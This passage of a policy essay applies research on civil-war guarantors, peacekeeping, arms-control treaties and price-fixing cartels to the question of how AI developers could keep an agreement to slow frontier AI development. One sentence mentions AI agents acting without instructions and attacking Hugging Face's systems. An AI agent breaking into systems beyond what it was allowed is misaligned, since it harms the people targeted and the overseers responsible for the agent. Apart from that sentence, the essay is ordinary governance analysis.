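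By Kydd's logic, a company might find a warning more believable if it came from one of its own investors. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it also announced an investment in Anthropic. If Microsoft told OpenAI that Anthropic really would resume racing unless it got a better offer, OpenAI would know that Microsoft stood to lose from any unnecessary concession OpenAI made. But Microsoft also develops AI itself, so neither company is likely to share much information with it.

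The US government is the only candidate in the table that could readily add threats to a deal between American companies. But Werner and Yuen's findings suggest that companies that accept a speed limit mainly to please a president may abandon it when the president loses interest, unless the limit also suits them. Singapore is in much the same position as Ahtisaari was. It could help Washington and Beijing write an agreement they already wanted, but it couldn't make up for what either expected to lose by waiting.

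Honest information can make a commitment problem worse. The public may have needed to know METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up, but the estimate also gave competitors reason to worry that the balance of power might soon shift. An evaluator that reports such news would do well to propose a response too, such as a waiting period before a developer uses each new model for research, so that competitors have some reason not to speed up.

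## Outside guarantors and the terms that kept peace after wars

A mediator can help rivals write a deal but can't make them keep it. A third-party guarantor might, because it is an outsider able and willing to punish whoever breaks the agreement. The best evidence about guarantors comes from civil wars, which end in compromise much less often than wars between states do. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) traces this difference to the moment when the two sides have to disarm.

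### Why civil war settlements fail at disarmament

Two states that make peace can both keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other is about as well defended as before. A government and its rebels, however, have to form one country with one army. Once the rebels hand over their weapons and territory, they can't enforce the rest of the agreement or survive an attack. Walter argues that this is why civil wars often continue even after the two sides settle the issues they fought about. Robert Mugabe, who led rebels against white rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said he would rather control the army and give his opponents every seat in parliament than the reverse.

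Disarming in small steps doesn't remove the danger, because one side eventually becomes too weak to defend itself and the other can wait until then to attack. Even a small risk of attack can keep a side from disarming. Suppose peace is worth 60 to the rebels and continued war is worth 40, while a massacre after they disarm would be a loss of 400. A plan that is 95 percent safe is worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 400 = 37 to them, so they keep fighting. If a guarantor halves the risk of a massacre to 2.5 percent, the plan is worth 48.5 and they disarm. The guarantor needs to protect them only until the country has a government and an army they can trust.

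In a later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter divided the process into starting talks, striking a bargain and carrying it out. Among civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992, 62 percent of negotiations produced a signed agreement, but the parties never carried out almost half of them. Heavy losses helped bring enemies into talks, and stalemates and mediators helped them reach a bargain. Whether they carried it out depended mainly on outside guarantees and power-sharing terms.

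### Six guarantees that worked

Walter's 1997 study covered 41 civil wars and counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years. All six settlements with an outside guarantee succeeded. Of the 35 wars without one, only two ended in a successful settlement.

| Settlement | What the guarantor provided | How the two sides shared power |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | A four-member cabinet, split equally |
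| Dominican Republic, 1965 | A smaller outside force | Extensive political and military terms |
| Sudan, 1972 | A personal promise from Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie | A southern regional government with its own revenue, and a southern army command drawn equally from both sides |
| Lebanon, 1976 | 30,000 Syrian troops | Almost no political terms |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 British and Commonwealth troops | Free elections, with a fifth of lower-house seats for whites |
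| Nicaragua, 1989 | 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers | Zones that the rebels could police, while the Sandinistas kept command of the army |

Guarantors sent the most troops where the sides had agreed on the least power-sharing. The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, also fit the argument, because neither side in either country had a large army of its own to disband.

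Outsiders might offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway. To check this, Walter looked separately at the 17 wars in which the two sides had seriously negotiated. All six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the other 11. Walter also examined agreements that failed. In Uganda in 1985, the two sides had agreed how to share power and form a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the planned peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the terms. In Chad in 1979, a unity government took office, but the promised African peacekeepers didn't arrive on time and the government collapsed within months.

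These cases suggest that the missing guarantee mattered, though outsiders may have stayed away because they expected the peace to fail. That possibility is hard to rule out because, as Dwyer (2017) noted in *Window for Peace*, nobody had yet systematically studied how guarantees come about. There were also only six successes, and some were limited. Historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, so the 1976 settlement is a doubtful success. Haile Selassie lost his throne in 1974 and could no longer protect anyone when Sudan's president broke up the southern region in 1983, ending the peace there.

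### Making betrayal harder from within

The political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie put more weight on what the former enemies can do for themselves. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), they studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They distinguished four kinds of power-sharing:

- **Political:** guaranteed seats or offices in the government.
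- **Military:** a place for both sides in the army.
- **Territorial:** self-government for a region.
- **Economic:** a share of resources or public spending.

The more kinds of power-sharing an agreement included, the more likely peace was to last. A group with officers in the army and ministers in the cabinet can see a betrayal coming and obstruct it, even if a distant power loses interest. Granting these positions is also a credible sign of good faith, since a government that planned to crush the rebels would not want them inside its army.

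Enemies that trust each other enough to share power may be the most likely to keep the peace anyway. Hartzell and Hoddie controlled for factors such as the war's length and intensity, but nobody can measure goodwill directly. Walter agrees that power-sharing helps and can reduce how many troops a guarantor needs, but doubts that it is enough on its own. During Nigeria's civil war, the government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas. The Ibos still feared a massacre, and the war ended in their defeat.

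### What was missing in Angola

Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement on May 31, 1991, after 16 years of war. They promised to disband most of their forces, form a joint army and hold an election in September 1992. The United Nations sent a few hundred unarmed military observers to a country more than twice the size of France. The observers could report that both sides were keeping soldiers out of the new army, but could not stop them. The winner of the election would hold the presidency alone, so the loser had little reason to accept defeat. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, came second in the election, alleged fraud and went back to war. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) dates the return to war to October 11, 1992.

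Angola lacked an outsider able to punish a breach. Walter notes that in 1993 UNITA refused to resume disarming until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place. UNITA and the government signed another agreement in November 1994, and the UN sent several thousand troops, but war resumed in December 1998. UNITA had been selling diamonds to buy weapons, and the UN could neither cut off that income in time nor defeat UNITA's army. More troops were not enough because the UN still couldn't make UNITA lose more than it gained from breaking the agreement. In Mozambique, by contrast, the UN sent thousands of armed troops and delayed the election by a year, until most fighters had left their armies. The rebels lost the vote and accepted the result. They also had no comparable supply of diamonds.

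Walter's cases suggest three conditions for a credible guarantor:

1. **A stake in the outcome.** An alliance, an investment or an old colonial tie gives the guarantor its own reason to act. It needn't be neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain favored them, which reassured them as they gave up power.
2. **The ability to punish.** The guarantor must be strong enough to act against either side. It can show that it means to by stationing troops where any attack would hit them.
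3. **The will to stay.** The guarantor has to remain until the parties have a working government and army. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 on an announced schedule, and the fighting soon resumed.

Walter adds that a promise from a group of countries is usually weaker than one from a single country, because hesitation by any member makes the others less believable.

### Which ceasefire terms keep peace between states

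Enemies that keep their armies may need less outside help to maintain peace. Fortna (2003) found in *Scraps of Paper?* that peace after wars between states tended to last longer if the ceasefire included a demilitarized zone, peacekeepers, an explicit outside guarantee or a joint commission to settle disputes.

Fortna controlled for how decisively the war had ended, how costly it had been and other factors that affect the risk of a new war, because strong agreements might be more common between enemies who were already unlikely to fight again. Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. In *Peace Time*, Fortna argues that such terms help even the deadliest enemies, which makes it less likely that the result comes from strong agreements being signed by enemies who were unlikely to fight again anyway.

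The Korean armistice of 1953 shows that some terms can outlast others. It created a demilitarized zone four kilometers wide and a joint commission to deal with violations. It also barred both sides from bringing in stronger weapons, and inspectors from neutral countries were to monitor compliance. By 1957 the inspections had broken down, and the American-led command had renounced the weapons limit, accusing North Korea of violating it. The zone still separates the two armies, and full-scale war hasn't resumed. This can't be attributed to the zone alone, since the United States also promised to defend South Korea and kept troops there.

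Peacekeepers between states are usually too few and too lightly armed to stop an army, but *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) explains how they can still help a ceasefire last. A ceasefire depends on each side holding its fire as long as the other does. Observers make a surprise attack slightly harder and can establish who started a clash, so an aggressor can't easily claim to be the victim. They can also deal with accidents. If a soldier fires without orders, the other side's leaders can file a complaint with the observers, when they might otherwise have fired back to avoid looking weak. Accepting or expelling observers also signals a side's intentions. Egypt ordered UN troops out in May 1967, less than three weeks before its war with Israel.

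### Do peacekeepers only go where peace is easy?

Peacekeepers, like mediators, may look ineffective because they go to the hardest conflicts. According to *Interstate Peacekeeping*, another war eventually followed in over half of the interstate cases where peacekeepers were present.

Fortna found the same pattern in 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars. Peacekeepers went to 11 percent of wars that ended in victory but 78 percent of those that ended in an informal truce, where both sides could still fight. Fortna adjusted for how each war ended, its death toll and length, the country's level of development and several other factors. With these adjustments, the risk of another war after 1989 was almost 70 percent lower while peacekeepers were present, and 84 percent lower counting the benefits that remained after they left. From 1947 to 1999, the risk was about a third lower while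 they were present, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Walter concluded that unarmed peacekeepers without military backup do little good. Yet in Fortna's data from after 1989, observer missions reduced the risk of renewed war by 81 percent and lightly armed forces by 86 percent, compared with 43 percent for missions that could impose peace by force. These figures are imprecise because there were only about 50 cases, and the forceful missions all went to complicated wars with at least three factions. Walter also asked what gets enemies to reach and carry out a settlement, whereas Fortna asked what keeps the peace once they have stopped shooting. Observers may be enough when both sides want peace but fear each other, but they were not enough in Angola, where one side was ready to fight if it lost an election.

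Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the field in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace across many studies, despite known problems with the data, and urged researchers to study how, when and why peacekeeping works. Ratner, who summarized the review for the online magazine Inkstick, stresses that violence against civilians consistently falls when peacekeepers arrive. At a Brookings (2021) event, Howard said that a mission usually feels like a failure to the people in it because they can't see what would have happened without them.

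Two studies deal with selection more directly than Fortna did. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) matched wars that received UN missions with similar wars that didn't. They found that missions made peace last longer after a war but did not help end wars still under way. Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek used the fact that African countries take turns on the UN Security Council. Members steer peacekeepers toward the wars they care about, so the rotation changes where troops go for reasons unrelated to how hard a war is to settle. These troops still made civilians safer. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although both studies are better evidence about troops than about promises.

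### What AI developers could borrow

Developers in a pacing agreement would be more like states after a ceasefire than rebels after a civil war. Each would keep its chips, researchers and models, so it could race again if a rival cheated. They would need a guarantor most if complying left one of them unable to recover, such as by ceasing to compete, as described in OpenAI's charter, or by losing its investors.

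The closest equivalent of a demilitarized zone would be a set of large computing clusters where developers trained frontier models only under inspection. Training such a model anywhere else would be a breach, whatever the developer said about its purpose. Korea's history suggests that a clear boundary may last longer than a cap on capability. But soldiers have no ordinary reason to be in a demilitarized zone, while an AI cluster may serve customers and train models on the same chips. Inspectors would have to distinguish serving from training without learning the company's secrets. A developer could also spread its training over many small sites or rent chips abroad. As training methods improved, it could do more with clusters too small to fall under the rules, so the parties would have to keep expanding the zone. Even a zone that worked might only delay conflict, which is the most that monitors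 between two armies can do, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace*.

Phased steps could reduce the risk of being the only company to slow down. The cases of Angola and Mozambique suggest putting the checks before the dangerous step. Evaluators could arrive first and show that they can detect a hidden training run before any developer accepts a strict limit. Each company could then place another tenth of its chips under inspection once its rivals had done the same. This works well while every company can still respond to a breach. It fails when a company is close to losing that ability, or if a research breakthrough between two steps makes the uninspected chips enough for a breakout.

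Developers could also set up a joint commission to investigate suspicious events. An AI agent that acts without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, is like a soldier who fires without orders. If such an agent broke into a competitor's systems during a pacing agreement, the competitor might mistake it for a deliberate attempt to steal research. A commission with access to both companies' records could establish what happened before either resumed racing. An army knows when it has been shot at, but a company may never learn that a rival has secretly trained a model, so the commission would depend on embedded evaluators to find the most serious breaches. It would also have to reach its findings in far less time than the eleven weeks METR spent assessing Anthropic.

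A deposit held by an outsider would make a breach more expensive. Suppose again that winning is worth $300 billion to a developer and that inspectors catch 80 percent of breaches in time. A developer that is caught gains nothing and loses its deposit. Before counting the lost deposit, cheating brings in 0.2 × 300 = $60 billion on average, so the deposit must be more than 60/0.8 = $75 billion to deter it. That is nearly everything Anthropic raised in its record share offering. Better monitoring would make the deposit far more affordable, since about $16 billion is enough if inspectors catch 95 percent of breaches.

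The deposit also has to be something a company can't copy, such as chips or money. The files that make up a trained model would not work, because the company could keep a duplicate. The harder problem is that the outsider would need to rule against a powerful company on disputed evidence and then keep the deposit. A developer that expected the outsider to hesitate would not expect to lose its deposit.

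Companies could share power through shared ownership. In a two-company race, the winner might end up worth 100 and the loser nothing. If each company's owners held 70 percent of their own company and 30 percent of the other, they would get 70 if their own company won and 30 if it lost. Winning would then be worth only 40 more to them than losing, instead of 100. This would weaken the incentive to race, and it would not require monitoring. But a chief executive might still want to win for other reasons, competition authorities would probably object, and a third developer outside the arrangement could overtake both.

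None of the outsiders now close to the AI companies meets all three of Walter's conditions. Embedded evaluators can see a breach but can do little to punish it beyond reporting it. A company can also send them away, though that would alarm its rivals, much as Egypt's expulsion of UN troops alarmed Israel. Nvidia could punish a developer severely by refusing to sell it chips, but it earns more when developers race. A national government can punish companies under its authority, but no outsider has that power over the United States or China. Fortna found that peacekeepers rarely went to countries with large armies, even ones much weaker than these two. India and Nigeria, for example, refused them in their own civil wars.

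## Agreements kept without an enforcer: arms treaties and cartels

Without a credible guarantor, a pacing agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because the long-term losses from breaking it would exceed the immediate gains. Rival navies and superpowers have kept some arms treaties on these terms, and rival companies have kept price-fixing deals that no court would enforce.

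### Gains today and losses later

Suppose two developers each earn 3 a month while both obey a speed limit, and 1 a month if both race. If only one breaks the limit, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If they faced this choice only once, both would race. But they face it every month, and each can threaten to race from then on if it catches the other cheating.

Write *R* for the monthly payoff from obeying, *T* for the payoff from cheating unnoticed and *P* for the payoff from racing. If the other side needs *k* months to detect and answer a breach, obeying is at least as good as cheating when

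δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Here δ is the discount factor, which is lower when a company is impatient or the rivalry may end soon. The right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the rivalry has a 10 percent chance of ending each month, perhaps because one company runs out of money or wins permanently, δ is 0.9 and the agreement holds as long as detection takes no more than 6.6 months.

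The terms of the deal also affect how fast monitoring has to be. If the same two developers split their joint earnings 4 to 2 instead of 3 to 3, the one earning 2 has more to gain by cheating, so monitoring has to be much faster.

| Chance each month that the rivalry ends | Slowest detection that deters cheating, even deal | Slowest detection, 4-to-2 deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 months | 14.2 months |
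| 10% | 6.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 20% | 3.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 40% | 1.4 months | 0.6 months |

If the monthly chance is 20 percent, an evaluator that needed eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, would be fast enough for the even deal but much too slow for the lopsided one. The bottom rows apply to developers that expect the race to be settled within the next year.

The condition also assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, either superpower could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere and respond with a test of its own. A victim could not retaliate after a successful breakout, which is why Gan's response window is important.

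### Why a long future can delay a deal

By this logic, rivals who expect to face each other for decades should find it easiest to cooperate. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) showed that they may also take longest to agree. Before they can enforce a deal they have to choose one, and each prefers different terms. Fearon treats this choice as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives in. When both sides care more about the future, they gain more from better terms and lose less by waiting, so each has more reason to hold out.

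In Fearon's example, having no agreement is so bad that a side is only 20 percent better off getting its preferred terms than accepting the other side's. If both sides discount the future by 10 percent a year, they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. At 5 percent, by the same formula, the average wait doubles and the chance of agreeing within a year falls to 39 percent. These figures describe the slowest of several possible outcomes. They also depend on the sides having only two deals to choose from, and Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer when they can offer any compromise.

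The early Cold War fits the argument fairly well. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He thought the arms race was costly and expected the Soviets to tire of it first. Poor monitoring also made an agreement harder, since the Soviets refused inspections that they thought would be used for espionage. Trade talks give clearer evidence. In the negotiations that ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions only when the American president's authority to sign was about to expire.

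Fearon also explains why some agreements are easy to reach. If nobody expects a deal to be enforced, its terms aren't worth fighting over, and governments may sign something vague for political reasons. The White House Accord was reached within weeks of Amodei's call for pacing, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. A long quarrel over how much computing power each company could use for training would be more encouraging, because it would suggest that the companies expected the limits to be enforced.

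### Four treaties compared

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | What a breach cost | How it ended or endured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Size, guns and total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | No inspectors; navies watched one another's shipyards | Rivals could start building again | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it expired at the end of 1936 |
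| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | No inspections | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto | Still in force, despite a huge Soviet violation |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | The other side could leave and rebuild | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
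| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports, plus independent measurements of the air | Possible loss of trade and financial help | Still in force, with almost all of the listed chemicals phased out |

The naval treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreigners could observe. A navy that saw a rival cheating had time to respond before the new ship sailed. But the treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those until another treaty limited them in 1930. Kaplan raises a similar objection to a limit on perplexity, which is that developers could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning. Japan, which was allowed only three fifths of the American or British tonnage in battleships, ended the treaty. This partly fits Fearon's argument that a state disadvantaged by an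 unequal deal is more tempted to break it, but France and Italy had accepted even lower limits than Japan.

Biological weapons are at the opposite extreme, because work on them can look like ordinary vaccine research. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that none of the convention's 189 parties has ever withdrawn. A government that can cheat in secret has no need to withdraw, so a treaty's survival is poor evidence that its members obey it.

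Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. The measurements identified the missile and revealed little else, which is the sort of monitoring that Coe and Vaynman's trade-off favors. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent, because researchers can't yet look inside a model and produce evidence of what it will do that experts everywhere would accept.

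Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Leaving was the main punishment available, but it also freed Russia from the treaty. The United States had another reason to leave, since China had never joined and had built large numbers of the missiles the treaty banned. An agreement among American AI companies could fail in the same way if outsiders kept advancing.

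From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and they later restricted exports to those countries and trade in products such as refrigerators. Suppose a country saves 4 a year by staying out but would lose 10 if the whole world market closed to it. When members make up 30 percent of the market, it loses only 3 and stays out. Once they make up 50 percent, it loses 5 and does better by joining. Its joining then increases the loss for countries still outside. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It helped that richer members paid poorer ones to comply, and that large chemical companies could sell substitutes.

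Emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the ozone treaty, began to rise around 2012, but scientists did not report the rise until 2018. A year later they traced much of it to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The six-year delay did limited harm to the ozone layer, but a secret AI project would need far less time to do something irreversible.

The protocol's trade rules would be easier to copy. Countries that agreed to pace AI could refuse to sell chips to developers outside the agreement, or keep those developers' models out of their markets. This works only if the members control something that outsiders need and can't soon make for themselves.

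### What price-fixers learned

A cartel is a group of companies that agree not to compete fully, usually by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Cartels are the closest example of rival firms keeping promises without a court to enforce them, since members can't sue one another for cheating on an illegal agreement. Whether AI companies could lawfully agree on the pace of development is a separate question.

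In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts were the main weakness of cartels. A member can offer a discount to a few large customers, and the others may notice only that their own sales have fallen, which could also be due to a weak market. Stigler thought that fixing market shares was probably the most efficient defense, because a cheater can't hide that it is selling more than its share. Later theorists replied that the threat of a price war can hold a cartel together. But when members can't tell cheating from bad luck, they may have to start a price war even though nobody has cheated.

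Cartels have held together better than Stigler's argument suggests. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and fewer than a tenth broke up within two years. Only six ended mainly because of cheating. In many others, members cheated occasionally without destroying the cartel.

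That count probably makes cartel members look more loyal than they were. Nearly 80 percent of the cartels ended when the authorities intervened, sometimes after a member had betrayed the others by confessing in return for leniency. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to a cartel that no longer had much effect on prices while keeping quiet about a more successful one. The sample also leaves out every cartel that the authorities never caught, and nobody knows whether those lasted longer. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates of the share of cartels that are ever uncovered fall between 10 and 33 percent.

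An earlier review of the research, Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that cartels failed most often because of new competitors and disputes over terms. The vitamin B6 cartel collapsed after Chinese producers, who were not members, increased their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. An agreement among frontier AI developers would be similarly exposed to competitors outside it. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

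How members dealt with small deviations also mattered. About 80 percent of the 81 cartels exchanged data on sales, production or prices. Some asked outside auditors to certify the figures, and several European cartels used a Swiss company that collected each member's data and reported only the totals. A third had agreed in advance how to compensate members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer well ahead of its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with such compensation rules were significantly less likely to break up. Almost every cartel could threaten retaliation, but the durable ones rarely had to carry it out. Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels that punished members were more likely to collapse, though punishment may not have been the cause, since troubled cartels have more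 violations to punish.

A pacing agreement could borrow the idea of compensation. A developer that used more than its share of computing power for training, whether by accident or not, could give up the same amount in the next quarter or rent that much capacity to its rivals. The others could then respond to a small breach without resuming the race.

Financial weakness is another warning sign. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a member close to bankruptcy were more likely to fail, because such a company can't wait for future profits and may not be around to suffer retaliation. Market interest rates made no clear difference to these international cartels, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of more than 500 American cartels, found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. In an agreement among AI developers, the greatest risk may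 come from a developer that is running out of money, even if it sincerely intends to comply.

The record of cartels probably makes pacing look easier to sustain than it would be. A vitamin producer that secretly cut its price could win customers for a few months, but its rivals could then match the price. An AI developer that cheated might gain a lead that its rivals could never close. Fixing prices also raises every member's profits immediately, whereas developers that slow down give up growth in return for a lower risk of disaster. Two things do favor frontier developers. They are few, as members of successful cartels usually are, and they could use auditors openly, whereas the price-fixers had to keep their deals going while hiding the evidence from the police.

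### Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe draw on a different sort of cartel in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, for two reasons. Military and civilian AI are nearly indistinguishable, since software that manages deliveries can also direct drones. AI is also used in so much of the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would see far more than they came to check, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

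They suggest that leading governments and companies should instead agree to keep military AI recognizable. Members of this "AI cartel" might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in ways not required of civilian systems. Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground, so an observer could easily tell them apart.

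Members would withhold advanced military AI from countries that refused the standards, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group restrict nuclear exports to countries that don't meet its rules. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Similarly, American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could make compliance a condition of their contracts.

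This proposal would make an arms race easier to see, but it would not slow the development of AI. With a limit on speed, such as a cap on the size of every training run, inspectors could check compliance without having to tell military from civilian AI. Inspections could still expose secrets. A government could also demand an exemption for its military laboratories, and inspectors would then have to tell the two apart again.

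Vaynman and Volpe say their cartel could last only if any secret advantage is small and short-lived, reaching AGI first does not let a state eliminate its rivals, and the rules do not expose companies' confidential information. They also assumed in 2025 that breakthroughs would remain fairly public because companies want to advertise them. Developers now use unreleased models in their own research, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR learned about the pace of that research. Breakthroughs are therefore less public than Vaynman and Volpe expected, and faster progress could make a secret advantage larger.

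### How an agreement should end

Parties may refuse to join an agreement they can't leave, but an easy exit weakens everyone's reason to comply. Finke examined the exit terms of treaties on weapons, climate and ozone and found that none specified a goal that would end the treaty once met. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. This gap is serious for AI because a limit that outlasted the danger would hold back large benefits.

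Finke considers a cap on the computing power that China and NATO members could use to train a model. The parties would raise the cap in steps as certain conditions were met.

| Condition for loosening the cap | How well it tracks the danger, in Finke's judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Poorly | Developers can prepare to race on that date |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Moderately | Calm under the cap doesn't mean faster progress is safe, and someone could stage an incident |
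| A joint international AI project exists | Moderately | A country whose participation is required could block it |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | Well | Experts don't agree on what would be enough |

Since nobody can yet write the last of these conditions precisely, Finke would let the parties begin without it. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for loosening it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two more years or end it. A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so Finke chose that period to give members time to react if an outsider started to catch up.

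Setting a limit first and deciding later how to end it is sensible, because the parties would otherwise have to resolve the hardest scientific question before doing anything. But as a five-year deadline approaches, each party has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. If the cap lapses unless everyone renews it, the party most willing to race can also demand better terms for its consent. Raising the cap in small steps would reduce both problems, since no single date would matter as much.

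The notice period may protect the parties less than it appears to. When the United States announced in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty in six months, it suspended its obligations at once, and Russia did the same. An AI developer that had paused training could resume within hours of such an announcement. Four months' notice would give the others time to respond only if the cap and the inspections stayed in force until the notice period ended.

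## When one government stands above the developers

Unlike cartel members, American AI developers may be able to get their agreement enforced. The US government can punish Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which meets one of Walter's conditions for a guarantor. It is much less clear whether the government also has a stake in the outcome and the will to keep enforcing the agreement.

### How law makes a promise believable

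Law can make a promise believable by making it expensive to break, most simply through a contract. Two developers could agree to cap the size of their training runs, and a court could order either one to pay damages for breaking the cap. But damages are meant to cover the other side's loss, and nobody can say what a few months' lead in AI is worth. An order to stop the training run would help more, provided it came within the response window.

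A license requirement lets a regulator prevent a breach instead of punishing it, because the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. Liability makes a developer compensate people after its systems harm them. Unlike a fixed fine, the payment grows with the damage, but no company can pay more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion that risks causing $2 trillion of damage therefore has a financial reason to act as if the damage were only $500 billion. Audits make a developer more likely to face the other consequences, though they impose no penalty themselves.

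Unlike any private arrangement, a statute can bind every developer in the country on the same day, so none of them has to slow down first and hope that the others follow.

### What a fine has to exceed

A fine deters a breach if *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and prove the breach, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the company's gain from the breach.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

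Suppose a company of that size breaks a rule by releasing a model early and earns an extra $170 million, or 1 percent of a quarter's revenue. The fine needed to deter it depends on how likely it is to be caught and whether it would keep the $170 million if caught.

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $680 million | $510 million |
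| 50% | $340 million | $170 million |
| 80% | $213 million | $43 million |
| 95% | $179 million | $9 million |

Even in the last case, the fine would have to be about nine times the maximum for a first violation. A state could charge several violations at once, but if the company kept its gain and the chance of detection were 80 percent, the state would need to charge more than 200.

The table also shows that good monitoring greatly reduces the necessary fine if the government can take the model off the market, but only slightly if the company keeps what it gained. Fines that grow with revenue would help too. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose AI provider's worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

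No plausible fine would deter a real breakout, so a regulator would have to stop the training run. If cheating raised a developer's chance of winning a $300 billion prize by 10 percentage points, cheating would be worth $30 billion to that developer. With an 80 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $37.5 billion to deter it.

Small fines still have some effect, because a proven violation can also drive away customers and give shareholders grounds to sue. But these are mostly the same pressures that failed to keep Anthropic to its 2023 promise to pause.

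### Binding only the companies that volunteer

SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and fines developers that don't follow theirs. Han and colleagues (2021) studied a stricter version of this idea in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development*. In their model, companies race for a large prize and decide whether to take precautions. A company that skips them moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it causes a disaster that wipes out its gains.

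If the prize is much larger than anything else at stake, two careful companies do better than two reckless ones when *r* > 1 − 1/*s*. But because a reckless company beats a careful one to the prize, caution spreads by itself only when *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. When *r* is between them, the companies race even though they would all be better off taking precautions.

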